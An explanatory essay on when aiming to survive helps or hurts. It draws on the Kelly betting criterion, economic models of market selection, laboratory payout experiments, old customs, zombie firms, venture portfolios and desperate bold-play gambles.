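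The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Peters wrote in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that his criterion is mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, so both lead to the same choices for bets that multiply wealth. Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor becomes almost certain to beat anyone following an essentially different strategy as the number of rounds grows. Ziemba, who defends Kelly's rule, accepts that it suits only one kind of utility and that its followers can lose nearly everything in any finite run.

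They disagree about whether growth is the right goal for everyone, and Samuelson's side has the better argument. But the advice to avoid ruin does not depend on who is right. Of the four utilities in the table, only the first, which values every extra dollar equally regardless of wealth, leads anyone to stake everything. The other three lead to different degrees of caution, but all of them keep the player from going broke.

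### The conditions that make ruin so costly

The case for ruling out ruin before considering anything else is strongest when the loss cannot be undone, the exposure recurs, gains compound, and there is nobody to share the risk.

Suppose that someone with a steady job sets aside $25 a week for the tripling bet and stakes all of it. They lose the whole stake in about half the weeks, but after a year they are $650 ahead on average, with only about a 1 per cent chance of being behind. Their next pay replaces each loss, and the stake stays at $25 however well they do. Betting only a quarter of the $25 to be safe would cut their average profit to a quarter and leave them just as likely to finish behind. Before applying a survival constraint, then, one has to ask whether a loss would stop the person from continuing or only use up that week's money.

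When a loss is final, the more often a risk is repeated, the smaller it must be to be acceptable. A 1 per cent chance of death may be worth taking once, for an operation that cures a serious illness, but intolerable if repeated every year. Some risks, such as a round of Russian roulette, are large enough that there is good reason to refuse them even once.

Going broke early costs more when gains compound. In the tripling bet, a player who stakes a quarter of their money each round typically turns $1 into about $361 after 100 rounds, so going broke at the start forfeits that growth as well as the dollar. The poker player who never raises the stakes loses only a constant $100 for each hour of missed play.

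Sharing matters because it can give each player the average winnings of the group. If the 1,024 players who staked everything ten times had agreed to divide the proceeds, each would have ended with about 58 times the original sum. Without that agreement, the winner keeps 59,049 times the original sum and the other 1,023 get nothing.

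## Does competition leave the best policies standing?

Anyone who judged policies by the one winner among the 1,024 players would stake everything on every round, but the 1,023 losers did that too. Luck alone decides that game, but firms also differ in how well they are run, and many economists have thought that the better-run ones survive competition. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not act as if they were maximising profit, or investors who do not act as if their beliefs were correct.

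### Alchian's travellers and Friedman's firms

Economists usually trace the hypothesis to two essays, which make rather different claims. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the fact that firms cannot know how their decisions will turn out. The goal of maximising profit therefore does not settle whether a firm should choose a plan with a higher average profit or one with a narrower spread of results. But a firm can survive without solving this problem. It only has to make some profit, by reasoning or by luck, which requires being better than its actual rivals, who may not be very good.

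Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on it are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, the traffic will be on that road instead, although no traveller has changed roads.

An economist can learn from these survivors where the petrol is, but not which of them chose wisely. Alchian thought this was enough to predict how an industry will respond to a change. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the industry will end up using less labour per machine.

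Alchian argued that nobody can infer anything from a firm's hundred years in business without knowing how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. He was answering people who took the long lives of certain firms as proof of good management, and he used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand. (The usual formula gives closer to 80 and 8.) He added that there might even be fewer old firms than luck alone would produce.

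In *One analogy can hide another*, Levallois (2009) traces this way of thinking to Alchian's work on military systems at the RAND Corporation. Levallois finds that the argument uses biological vocabulary but takes its logic from statistical mechanics, the part of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without tracking individual molecules.

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a firm will prosper and grow if its habits happen to match what a profit maximiser would do. Otherwise it will lose resources and need outside money to keep going. He therefore thought that economists could treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns, even if no manager did the calculation.

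Friedman dismissed surveys of how businessmen make decisions as about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. This is a sound warning about survivors' testimony, but his argument from selection also relies on survivors, since it assumes that firms still in business must have come close to maximising profit. However, he put less weight on selection than on the profit-maximisation hypothesis's record of successful predictions.

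Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection itself. Several have since done so, and one model produces the opposite of Friedman's conclusion.

### Why the most profitable policy ends in bankruptcy

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, describe a firm whose earnings vary at random around a positive average. The firm adds its earnings to a reserve, pays its owners from it, and goes bankrupt if the reserve ever falls to zero. The owners want the highest expected total of payouts, after discounting later payouts for interest. Dutta and Radner define profit by payouts because every payout brings bankruptcy closer, so a firm that maximised its expected earnings would never pay its owners anything.

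The best policy for these owners is to take nothing until the reserve reaches a certain level, and then to take everything above that level at once. Each extra dollar in the reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but by less as the reserve grows, so past some point the owners do better to take the dollar now. The reserve therefore never grows beyond that level. Each time it gets there, it has some chance of falling to zero before it recovers, so bankruptcy is certain eventually.

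A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can escape this. Let d be the average earnings it keeps each year, y its starting reserve and v the variance of a year's earnings. The chance that it ever goes bankrupt is

$$e^{-2dy/v}$$

This is the formula for a poker player who never spends the winnings. Here too, the reserve keeps growing, so the yearly risks of ruin don't add up to certainty.

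Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Under Dutta and Radner's formulas, the firm maximises profit by paying out everything above about $84 million. The table compares this policy with fixed yearly payouts for a firm that starts with $84 million.

| Payout policy | Chance of lasting for ever | Value of the payouts to the owners |
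|---|---|---|
| Everything above $84 million | 0% | $200 million |
| $9 million a year | 34% | $142 million |
| $8 million a year | 57% | $134 million |
| $5 million a year | 88% | $94 million |
| Nothing | 98.5% | $0 |

Ranking these policies by survival exactly reverses their ranking by what the owners receive. The formula also leaves out real firms' ability to choose how much risk to take. When Dutta and Radner let the firm choose, the maximiser behaves near bankruptcy as if only survival mattered. When its reserve is full, it picks the projects with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk.

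Dutta and Radner show that firms that do not maximise profit can raise money unless the firms with the best prospects can absorb all the capital on offer. Friedman might object that nobody would finance such firms, but investors who put $84 million into the firm that pays $8 million a year get payouts worth $134 million. If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the number of maximisers levels off because they eventually fail as fast as they arrive, while the firms that last for ever accumulate. After a long time, nearly all the firms in existence are ones that did not maximise profit.

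However, this may take a very long time. In the example, a maximiser with a full reserve lasts about 121 years on average. If 50 maximisers and 50 firms paying $8 million start every year, it takes about 1,900 years for the second kind to make up nine in ten firms. If these firms disappeared as fast as North American public companies do, mergers and other causes would remove most of both kinds long before payout policies had much effect on which ones were left.

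The result is still a good reason to be cautious about advice from the oldest firms. In this model, nearly all of them would recommend large reserves and modest payouts, because the firms that served their owners best would have paid out most of their money and then failed. Experimenters have since given players a version of this payout problem in a laboratory.

### Wealth, rescues and takeovers

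Counting survivors can also give a different result from measuring their wealth. In *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001), agents meet at random and compete, and those who go bankrupt drop out. Some try to maximise their expected profit from each encounter, while others try only to maximise their chance of surviving it. In the long run, the survival-seekers always make up more than half of the agents, and can make up nearly all of them, but the profit maximisers always hold at least half of the wealth, and can hold nearly all of it.

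This result weakens the case against Friedman, since economists who predict prices and output care more about which firms hold the capital than about the number of firms. But it comes from a model of random encounters, and it does not show that wealth would be divided the same way among Dutta and Radner's firms.

Dutta and Radner consider several objections to their result, including that investors might rescue a bankrupt firm that still has good prospects. If rescue costs too much, investors will let the firm fail and the result still holds. If it is cheap enough, a maximising firm will need repeated rescues but will survive. Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue might cost more than the last until investors give up, which would preserve their result. But lenders could also learn from experience how to reorganise a firm more cheaply, and then maximisers could last indefinitely.

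Takeovers are a more serious problem for the theory. Suppose the firm paying $8 million a year has built its reserve up to $500 million. Its future payouts are worth about $160 million to its owners. A buyer who switched to the maximising policy could take out $416 million at once and keep a firm worth another $200 million. The firm usually becomes a more attractive target the longer it survives.

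Dutta and Radner point out that takeovers are expensive and can destroy the existing managers' knowledge, so the threat may limit hoarding without ending it. But if the threat keeps a firm's reserve below any fixed ceiling, however high, the firm will eventually go bankrupt, as the maximiser does. Effective takeovers might therefore leave no permanent survivors of either kind.

Firms in Dutta and Radner's model compete for capital but not for customers. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models competition for customers, and its result supports Friedman. One firm enters the industry in each period, picks its output at random and never changes it, and leaves if its accumulated profits turn negative. As more firms enter, prices fall. If each firm is tiny compared with the market and entry is cheap, the only long-run survivors are those that have the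 best technology, face the best demand and happen to have picked the output that maximises their profit, because even a slightly different output would then make a loss.

In this model, survival is a sign of a good policy, even though nobody in the industry has reasoned about which policy to choose. But this result depends on firms eventually trying every possible output between them, and on each firm's costs and customers' underlying tastes never changing. The model also leaves out bad years caused by chance, so no firm needs a reserve. Alchian had warned that selection works only on the policies that people try.

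Price changes can also keep selection from reaching a stable outcome. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, study firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximisers drive out other firms, as Friedman expected. But when firms with one technology grow, they push down the price of their output and become less profitable than firms with another technology. The economy can then cycle, with too much capital first in one kind of firm and then in another, even though every surviving firm maximises profit. When Blume and Easley also allow outside investment, mistaken investors can keep poorly run firms alive indefinitely, unless those investors run out of money.

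### Do investors with correct beliefs win?

Suppose two investors bet against each other every year on whether the harvest will be good. The chance is 50 per cent, which one investor knows, but the other believes it is 60 per cent. Both save the same share of their wealth and divide it between the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, as someone with logarithmic utility would. A good harvest multiplies the ratio of the mistaken investor's wealth to the other's by 60/50, and a bad one multiplies it by 40/50. One harvest of each kind multiplies the ratio by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the mistaken investor falls behind by about 2 per cent a year.

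The ratio of their wealth takes about 34 years to halve, but the investor with correct beliefs eventually owns practically everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that the result holds much more generally if the investors choose how much to save and have the same discount factor. A discount factor is the weight a person gives to spending next year compared with this year. In the example, it equals the share of wealth that each investor saves.

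A patient investor can survive being wrong. If the mistaken investor saves 98 per cent of their wealth each year and the other only 95 per cent, the extra saving adds about 3 per cent a year to the ratio of their wealth, more than the bad bets take away. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that when markets are complete, discount factors and beliefs entirely decide who survives. Markets are complete when people can trade a contract on every possible outcome. For repeated independent events like the harvest, the investor with the highest value of

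$$\ln \beta-\sum_s \pi_s\ln\frac{\pi_s}{p_s}$$

survives, where β is the discount factor, π the true probability of each outcome and p the investor's belief about it. The sum is zero for correct beliefs and grows as beliefs get worse. The patient but mistaken investor scores −0.041 and the better informed one −0.051, so the mistaken one takes over.

The formula has no term for how much risk a person likes, although that mattered a lot in the tripling bet. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the reasons. If all investors must save the same share of their wealth, those who bet by Kelly's rule with correct beliefs win. Other investors with correct beliefs can lose to people whose beliefs are wrong but whose bets happen to be closer to Kelly's. When people choose their own savings and can trade every contract, how close their bets are to Kelly's no longer decides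 who survives, provided the economy's total wealth stays within limits.

Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can insure against every event, so correct beliefs may not be enough for an investor to survive. Blume and Easley describe investors who are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Better informed investors see that saving now earns a poor return, so they act in their own interest by spending more and saving less, and their share of wealth shrinks to nothing. Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, found that incomplete markets can preserve a range of beliefs, including some wrong ones, whatever the investors' discount factors.

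Even when mistaken investors are bound to vanish from the market, they may take a long time to do so. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that an investor whose belief starts close to the truth but never quite reaches it can keep a significant share of the market for some time. The investors who are rich today may therefore include many who the theory predicts will eventually vanish.

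With enough investors, lucky ones can beat skilled ones. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, imagines an urn with one white ball and one red. In each period someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour, so the odds keep changing. Skilled traders can see what is in the urn before each draw. Each unskilled trader always assumes the same chance of red, but there is an unskilled trader for every possible chance.

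If the traders are fairly tolerant of risk, the skilled ones lose all their wealth. The unskilled traders' beliefs are individually wrong but average out to the right odds, so as a group they bet no worse than the skilled traders. They also save more, because each expects to profit from others' mistakes. The money ends up with the unskilled traders whose fixed guess happens to match the share of red balls in the urn once that share settles. Yet market prices still come to reflect the correct odds, so a forecaster could safely rely on them, even though the richest traders owe their wealth to a lucky guess.

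Which policies survive can also depend on the environment. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025), people whose way of reading evidence leads to extreme beliefs have the advantage when uncertainty is low, and people with milder beliefs have it when uncertainty is high. Conformists, who pull their beliefs towards the average, are the most likely to survive, because selection has removed the least accurate people and so keeps the average reasonably good. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether traders with limited reasoning persist depends instead on how the two types of trader affect each other's returns and on the difference in frictions between them.

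### Old customs

Alchian thought that many business conventions, such as standard mark-ups and customary accounting ratios, began as imitations of successful firms. A similar process may have produced customs much older than any firm. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that customs can carry knowledge that none of the people following them can explain.

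One of his examples is cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent most immediate symptoms. But the remaining cyanide could damage the thyroid and nerves over several years, and by then few people would think to blame the cooking. A cook who tested the method by leaving out one step at a time might well conclude that most of the work was unnecessary.

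The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and Henrich notes that chronic cyanide poisoning remained a health problem in Africa centuries later. This supports his claim that people do not easily work out such methods. It also suggests that selection among customs is slow when the harm takes years to appear, so a way of preparing food can be old and still dangerous. African cooks did develop effective ways of soaking and fermenting the roots, and outbreaks of paralysis have often followed droughts or wars in which people cut the process short.

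The best evidence that the Tukanoan method works comes from chemistry and comparisons of people's health. Its age is much weaker evidence, because useless customs can last just as long. Chinese kings consulted oracle bones more than 3,000 years ago, and people in many countries still visit diviners.

In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021), Ze Hong and Henrich argue that people often use divination to find things out, and they model mathematically how a method can seem more accurate than it is. One reason is that people report failures less often than successes. Suppose a diviner predicts the sex of 100 babies and gets 50 right. If families talk about every success but only one failure in five, their neighbours hear of 50 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 83 per cent. Hearing about another thousand babies would not correct the error, because the same share of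 failures would be missing.

In Hong and Henrich's model, misplaced confidence has two other causes. People who already believe strongly in divination need a lot of evidence to change their minds. People also infer beliefs from behaviour, so a doubter who visits the diviner just in case looks like a believer. The custom's popularity then becomes a reason to trust it, even if many of its users have doubts.

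Some customs may last because of a benefit that their users do not have in mind. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade and used the cracks to decide where to hunt. Henrich takes up Omar Khayyam Moore's suggestion that the cracks randomised the hunters' choices, which stopped them from returning too often to places the caribou had learned to avoid. This is a conjecture, and one can invent a hidden benefit for almost any custom that has lasted. Testing it would require comparing the catches of hunters who followed the cracks with those of hunters who did not.

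### When survival is evidence of merit

How much a policy's survival counts in its favour depends on how much more likely a good policy was to last than a bad one:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{lasted})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{lasted})}=\frac{P(\text{lasted}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{lasted}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose that a good custom has a 95 per cent chance of lasting through each generation and a bad one has a 90 per cent chance. After ten generations, the good custom is only 1.7 times as likely to have survived as the bad one. After fifty, it is about 15 times as likely. But if people never hear about the failures of a useless custom, it may last as well as a good one, and then even great age is no evidence that it works.

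The ratio can also be less than one. In the payout example, a firm that pays $8 million a year is more than 2,000 times as likely to last a thousand years as one that maximises the value of its payouts. If a good policy is the one that is best for the owners, surviving a thousand years would be strong evidence that a firm did not follow it.

Survival is good evidence for a policy only if bad policies fail often, and because of the faults that make them bad. A restaurant with poor food loses customers within months, but a cook whose food causes paralysis after several years may have taught the recipe to her daughters by then. People must also abandon failing policies faster than others adopt them. A remedy that helps nobody will still spread if each user, before giving it up, persuades more than one other person to try it.

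Conditions must also stay much the same, or a policy's past success will no longer be relevant, as with the travellers who were on the right road before the petrol moved. Survival can show only that a policy did better than the alternatives people tried. If every firm in a town closes on Sundays, their long lives don't show whether opening on Sundays would work better.

Someone thinking of dropping an old custom can often learn more from people who have already dropped it than from how long it has lasted. Communities that shortened their cassava processing suffered outbreaks of paralysis. Parents who stop asking a diviner to predict their baby's sex lose only a guess that was right half the time.

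## When does aiming to survive cost more than it is worth?

In Dutta and Radner's model, the firms most likely to last forever pay their owners less than firms that are certain to fail. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) tested which policy people choose when their own earnings depend on the choice.

Players went through 40 rounds, starting each with 40 points in an account. Before each round, the player set a ceiling, and the computer paid out anything above it. Five times a second, the balance rose or fell by a fixed amount, rising slightly more often than it fell. If the balance ran out, the player was bankrupt and earned nothing more that round, but kept whatever the account had already paid out. The round could also end at any moment, with a small constant probability, and the player then lost any points still in the account.

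Oprea ran the game with two sets of odds. The most profitable ceiling was about 7 points in both, so a player who cared only about money had no reason to behave differently. A player at that ceiling would usually survive the round with the first set of odds, but only 15 per cent of the time with the second.

Players moved decisively towards the best ceiling when the same choice served both profit and survival, but persistently kept too much cash in the account when the two goals conflicted.

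### What the extra cash cost

Oprea's *Supplement* to the paper (2014) gives full figures for a similar game of 50 rounds. Each movement was 1.5 points, 52 per cent of movements were upwards, and each movement had a 0.5 per cent chance of being the last. The most profitable ceiling was 10.84 points, but in the last few rounds the median player's ceiling was 24.5. The table shows the results of different ceilings, calculated from the rules.

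| Ceiling | Chance of surviving the round | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40 |
| 10.84 (most profitable) | 33% | 42 |
| 24.5 (median choice) | 77% | 35 |
| 40 | 95% | 21 |

The median player more than doubled their chance of survival but gave up about a sixth of their earnings to do so. They would have earned more by withdrawing all 40 points at the start and going bankrupt immediately. Even an account that could never go bankrupt would gain only about 12 points in an average round, so leaving 24.5 points at risk to protect that income makes little sense.

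Risk aversion cannot explain the hoarding. Points already paid out are safe, so a player who dislikes uncertain earnings should take cash out sooner. With a ceiling of 10.84, a player receives 29 points immediately, compared with 15.5 at a ceiling of 24.5. Oprea calculated that in the main experiment, earnings varied more at the median choice than at the best ceiling. An extremely risk-averse player would set the ceiling at zero. Very high ceilings also make earnings steadier, but only because the account hardly ever pays anything. With the odds that favoured survival, a ceiling of 40 was about as risky as a ceiling of 8 and earned half as much.

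Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains, does not fit well either, since bankrupt players kept the money already paid out. Oprea allows that players may have hated losing the chance to earn more. He also ruled out boredom as an explanation. In an earlier version with 159 players, people could adjust their ceilings during a round, so bankrupt players had to sit and wait. In the main experiment, nobody could act once the round had started, whether or not they survived, and the results were similar.

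Weaker incentives may explain part of the difference between the treatments. In the earlier version with the same best ceiling and an 88 per cent survival rate, a ceiling of 24.5 would have reduced earnings by about 12 points a round, compared with 7 in the game above. Players therefore had more to gain from learning when survival and profit were aligned. But incentives alone would not explain why, in that earlier version, going bankrupt also affected the next ceiling players set, even after Oprea accounted for their earnings.

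More practice did not help much. Oprea had 23 players set one ceiling for four separate accounts at once, which gave them four times as much feedback. With four accounts, at least one would survive about 80 per cent of the time at the best ceiling. Oprea expected this to make bankruptcy matter less to the players, but their median ceiling was still 23.

### A contest where survival paid

Pressure to survive can raise earnings if people would otherwise do something worse. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026), 336 students competed in groups of four for a prize of 100 points a round. Each player also had 100 points to spend or keep, and received a share of the prize equal to their share of the group's spending. After each round there was a one in ten chance that one player would have to leave. In half the sessions, the player who had earned least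 in that round left, and in the other half the computer picked someone at random.

If your three rivals spend 20 points each, you earn the most by spending about 17.5, which leaves you with 105.1 points. But your rivals then have 105.8 each, so you come last and may have to leave. If you spend 25, you finish with only 104.4, but you are ahead of your rivals, who have 103.5 each. Duffy and colleagues proved that a player who spends 25 never earns less than the average of the other three, whatever they do, and so can hardly ever be the one who has to leave.

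Players under this pressure settled at spending an average of 25 points once three players had left. Players who could be removed only by chance spent 27.7, more than made sense for either profit or survival. The pressure therefore raised the average payoff over all rounds from 96.6 points to 99.9. If everyone had followed the equilibrium strategy for maximising their own payoff, they would have spent 18.75 points each and earned 106.25.

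The benefits also went mostly to established players. Under pressure, more newcomers left at the first opportunity, while more of the others lasted the whole session. Average total earnings hardly changed ($15.62 against $15.29, not counting a $10 fee for taking part), but they became more unequal.

### Businesses that stay open

A real owner who keeps a weak business going may have better reasons than Oprea's players did. In *Survival of the fittest?*, Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997) tried to explain why some firms survive while others that perform equally well do not. In their model, owners close a business when its performance falls below a minimum they each set. That minimum is lower for owners who have poor job prospects, enjoy running the business or would lose a lot by changing occupation. Data on 1,547 founders of new American businesses strongly supported the model.

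Suppose two shops each earn their owners $30,000 a year. One owner could earn $50,000 elsewhere and closes the shop, while the other could earn only $25,000 and stays open. Both have chosen sensibly, but anyone who treats survival as a test of the business will conclude that the second shop was better run. If the first owner had stayed open just to avoid failing, survival would have cost them $20,000 a year.

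Paul Graham advises founders to give up their fallback options, but a founder with nowhere else to go will tolerate worse results, so the startup may last longer without being any better. Having no fallback may also make a founder work harder, but we couldn't tell from a higher survival rate alone whether founders had worked harder or tolerated worse results.

One compromise is to aim for survival first and profit later. In *Switching Focus in New Business Enterprise*, Ramezani Tehrani (2009) modelled when an owner should make the switch, citing Canadian figures that only half of new enterprises last three years and a fifth last ten. Ramezani Tehrani assumes that aiming for survival brings lower but steadier growth. The right time to switch depends on the business and on the owner's attitude to risk. A franchisee, for example, should switch later than a franchisor. Under some conditions,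 there is no right time to switch. The switch need not be permanent. An old firm that has just lost most of its cash should become cautious again, as the profit maximiser does in Dutta and Radner's model.

### Zombie firms

Lenders keep some firms alive. Economists call a firm a zombie if it keeps operating although it cannot cover its debts. Hofmann, Liu and Shim (2026), in *Zombie firms in emerging Asia*, counted firms whose operating profits had been too low to pay the interest on their loans for at least three years in a row. In ten Asian economies, the share of such firms rose from about 11 per cent in 2008 to 17 per cent in 2021. In 2021 they owed a fifth of all corporate debt.

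The zombie firms were older than the others, averaging 17 years against 13, and they paid slightly lower interest rates. They lost 4.9 per cent of the value of their assets a year, while the others made 4.7 per cent. So in this sample a firm's age would have been a misleading sign of its health.

About 95 per cent of zombie firms were still zombies a year later, partly because, by definition, a firm lost the label only after three good years in a row. Hofmann and colleagues also found that weak banks kept these firms going by renewing their loans, which lets a bank avoid admitting that it will not be repaid.

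Japan had gone through something similar in the 1990s. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, zombie firms' share of Japanese corporate assets rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 16 per cent in 1996, and in real estate from 5 per cent to 33 per cent.

A zombie can harm healthier firms by keeping workers, capital and customers that those firms could have used. *The Walking Dead?*, an OECD working paper, found that zombies limit healthy firms' expansion, discourage new firms from entering and hold back young ones. The prospect of zombies may also do damage. Aretz, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Creates Zombie Firms*, found that healthy firms cut investment that is costly to reverse when they expect creditors to keep failing rivals alive. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that the rise in zombies lowered growth in the Asian economies by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

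The size of the harm is disputed, however, because of a problem with how researchers usually measure it. They compare industries that have many zombies with industries that have few, and find that healthy firms do less well relative to zombies where there are more zombies. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini argue in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* that this would happen even if zombies did no harm, because researchers often use firms' performance to decide which ones are zombies.

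For example, suppose profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and firms below a cutoff that captures the worst tenth count as zombies. Healthy firms then earn 19.5 points more than zombies on average. If a recession lowers every firm's profit by the same amount, so that a fifth of firms fall below the same cutoff, the gap shrinks to 17.5 points, although no firm has hurt another. The firms that crossed the cutoff were the weakest of the healthy ones and are now the strongest of the zombies. Reclassifying them raises both averages, but the zombies' average rises more.

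The evidence that zombies keep new firms out seems stronger. *Zombie Firms and Productivity* (Andler, 2026) used French firms' tax records from 2009 to 2023. Zombies were 3.7 per cent of these firms but accounted for 8 per cent of employment. Industries with more zombies had fewer new firms, and fewer of their least productive firms closed. Direct harm to existing healthy firms was limited. These are associations, and a slump could both create zombies and discourage new firms from entering. Andler also found that some multinationals looked like zombies only because they had shifted their profits to other countries. Correcting for this reduced zombies' share of employment among multinationals by up to 10 percentage points.

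### A hundred ventures and one founder

Even when a firm would benefit from taking more risk, the person running it may not. Suppose a backer puts equal stakes into 100 independent ventures, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of returning 30 times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. On average the backer triples the money. The chance that all 100 fail is about 1 in 38,000. The backer needs four successes to make a profit and has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least that many, but each founder has a 90 per cent chance of failing.

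Now suppose that every venture could follow a safer plan, with an even chance of returning four times the stake. About 50 ventures would survive instead of 10, but the backer could expect only to double the money. A backer who judged the portfolio by its survival rate would choose the safer plan and give up a third of the expected payout. The founder, who has only one venture, may have good reason to prefer the safer plan.

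Real venture investments have even more lopsided results. The investment firm Correlation Ventures looked at more than 21,000 financings of American startups between 2004 and 2013. About 65 per cent returned less than the investors had put in, and only 4 per cent returned ten times the money or more. At that 4 per cent rate, a fund with ten companies would have no investment that did this well about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent of the time for a fund with 100 companies.

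The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found in their 2010 paper, *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, that founders of venture-backed companies received nothing for their shares in almost three-quarters of outcomes. In a draft two years earlier, they put the average reward at $4.4 million. Even so, they calculated that a founder with less than about $700,000 who valued wealth as −1/w, the most cautious of the four utilities in the betting example, would be better off in a salaried job.

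Like the 1,024 players who staked everything, founders could in principle protect one another by agreeing to share their winnings. But founders who thought their own prospects unusually good would be reluctant to join, and those who did join would have less reason to keep going when things went badly.

Spreading investments also protects a backer only if the ventures fail for different reasons. If all 100 sell to the same industry, one bad year there could close most of them.

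### When survival requires a gamble

So far, the cautious policy has had the best chance of survival, but that depends on what survival requires. Suppose you have 10, must pay 20 by tonight, and have time either to earn 5 safely or to make one bet. Earning 5 leaves you with 15, so you are certain to fail. Betting the 10 with a 40 per cent chance of doubling it, and otherwise losing it, leaves you with 8 on average, but it is the only option that gives you a chance of surviving.

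If there is time for several bets, how you divide the money among them matters. The table gives the chance of using even-money bets to turn 10 into 20 before losing everything.

| Stake on each bet | 40% chance of winning each bet | 60% chance of winning each bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 98% |

When the odds are against you, small bets are nearly hopeless. Each bet loses a fifth of the stake on average, and the game takes about 48 bets of 1 to finish, so the losses accumulate. Making many small bets helps you if the odds are in your favour, and staking everything at once gives up most of that advantage.

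The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed this problem in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). They proved that when the odds are unfavourable and the bets pay even money, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. This means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With 15 in hand, for example, bold play stakes only 5. If that bet loses, there is still 10 left for a second attempt, so the chance of reaching 20 is

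$$0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$$

If there were time before tonight's deadline to earn the safe 5 and then bet, doing both would raise the chance of survival from 40 to 64 per cent. Even someone who has to gamble should first take whatever they can get safely.

Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, uses the same idea to explain why poverty seems to make people both more cautious and more reckless. The model, developed with three co-authors, assumes that people need a certain level of resources to meet their basic needs. Just above this threshold, a small loss does great harm. For example, a tenant who pays only 90 per cent of the rent can still lose the home. Well below it, further losses make little difference, because people's basic needs are already unmet or a safety net prevents things from getting worse. People just above the threshold should therefore refuse even some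 bets that are favourable on average, while people below it should accept some unfavourable ones. Similarly, a football team losing 1–0 in the last minutes of a knockout match may send its goalkeeper forward, since losing 2–0 is hardly any worse.

Researchers have found both kinds of behaviour. In a sample of 17,000 Swedes, people with less money were less likely to put their savings into shares, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person invested. In the poorest 1 per cent of American postal districts in states with lotteries, the average adult spends $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1 per cent, although the tickets return only about 70 cents for each dollar spent.

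Neither finding tests the model strongly, because neither shows who was above their threshold and who was below. Without that information, the model can explain caution and recklessness equally well. People also buy lottery tickets for fun. A stronger test would be whether risk-taking varies more among poor people than among rich ones, and more from month to month for a poor person than for a rich one. The model predicts both, because small changes can push poor people across the threshold.

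For someone deciding whether to gamble, the main question is whether the threshold is real. Suppose that having the full 20 is worth 1 to you, having nothing is worth 0, and being left with 15 is worth v. If you have to choose between the job and the single bet, the bet is better only if

$$0.4>v$$

People who believe they have nothing left to lose may be wrong. If the landlord would accept 15 tonight and the rest next week, for example, v is close to 1 and the bet is a terrible idea.

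A desperate bet can also cost someone other than the bettor. Suppose the 10 belongs to a firm that owes its creditors 20. If the firm takes the safe 5 and closes, the creditors get 15. If it bets, they have a 40 per cent chance of getting 20 and otherwise get nothing, for an average of 8. The owners get nothing if the firm closes, so they lose nothing by betting. The bet gives them the same 40 per cent chance of staying in business and costs the creditors an average of 7.

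Creditors would normally refuse to renew the loan, but a weak bank may be in much the same position as the firm. Admitting that a large loan has gone bad could use up the bank's capital, while renewing it leaves a chance that both will recover. Hofmann and colleagues found that bad loans made up 5.2 per cent of lending at banks that lent to zombies, compared with 4.4 per cent at banks that lent to other firms. If both the firm and the bank fail, the bank's depositors or taxpayers may have to cover part of the loss.
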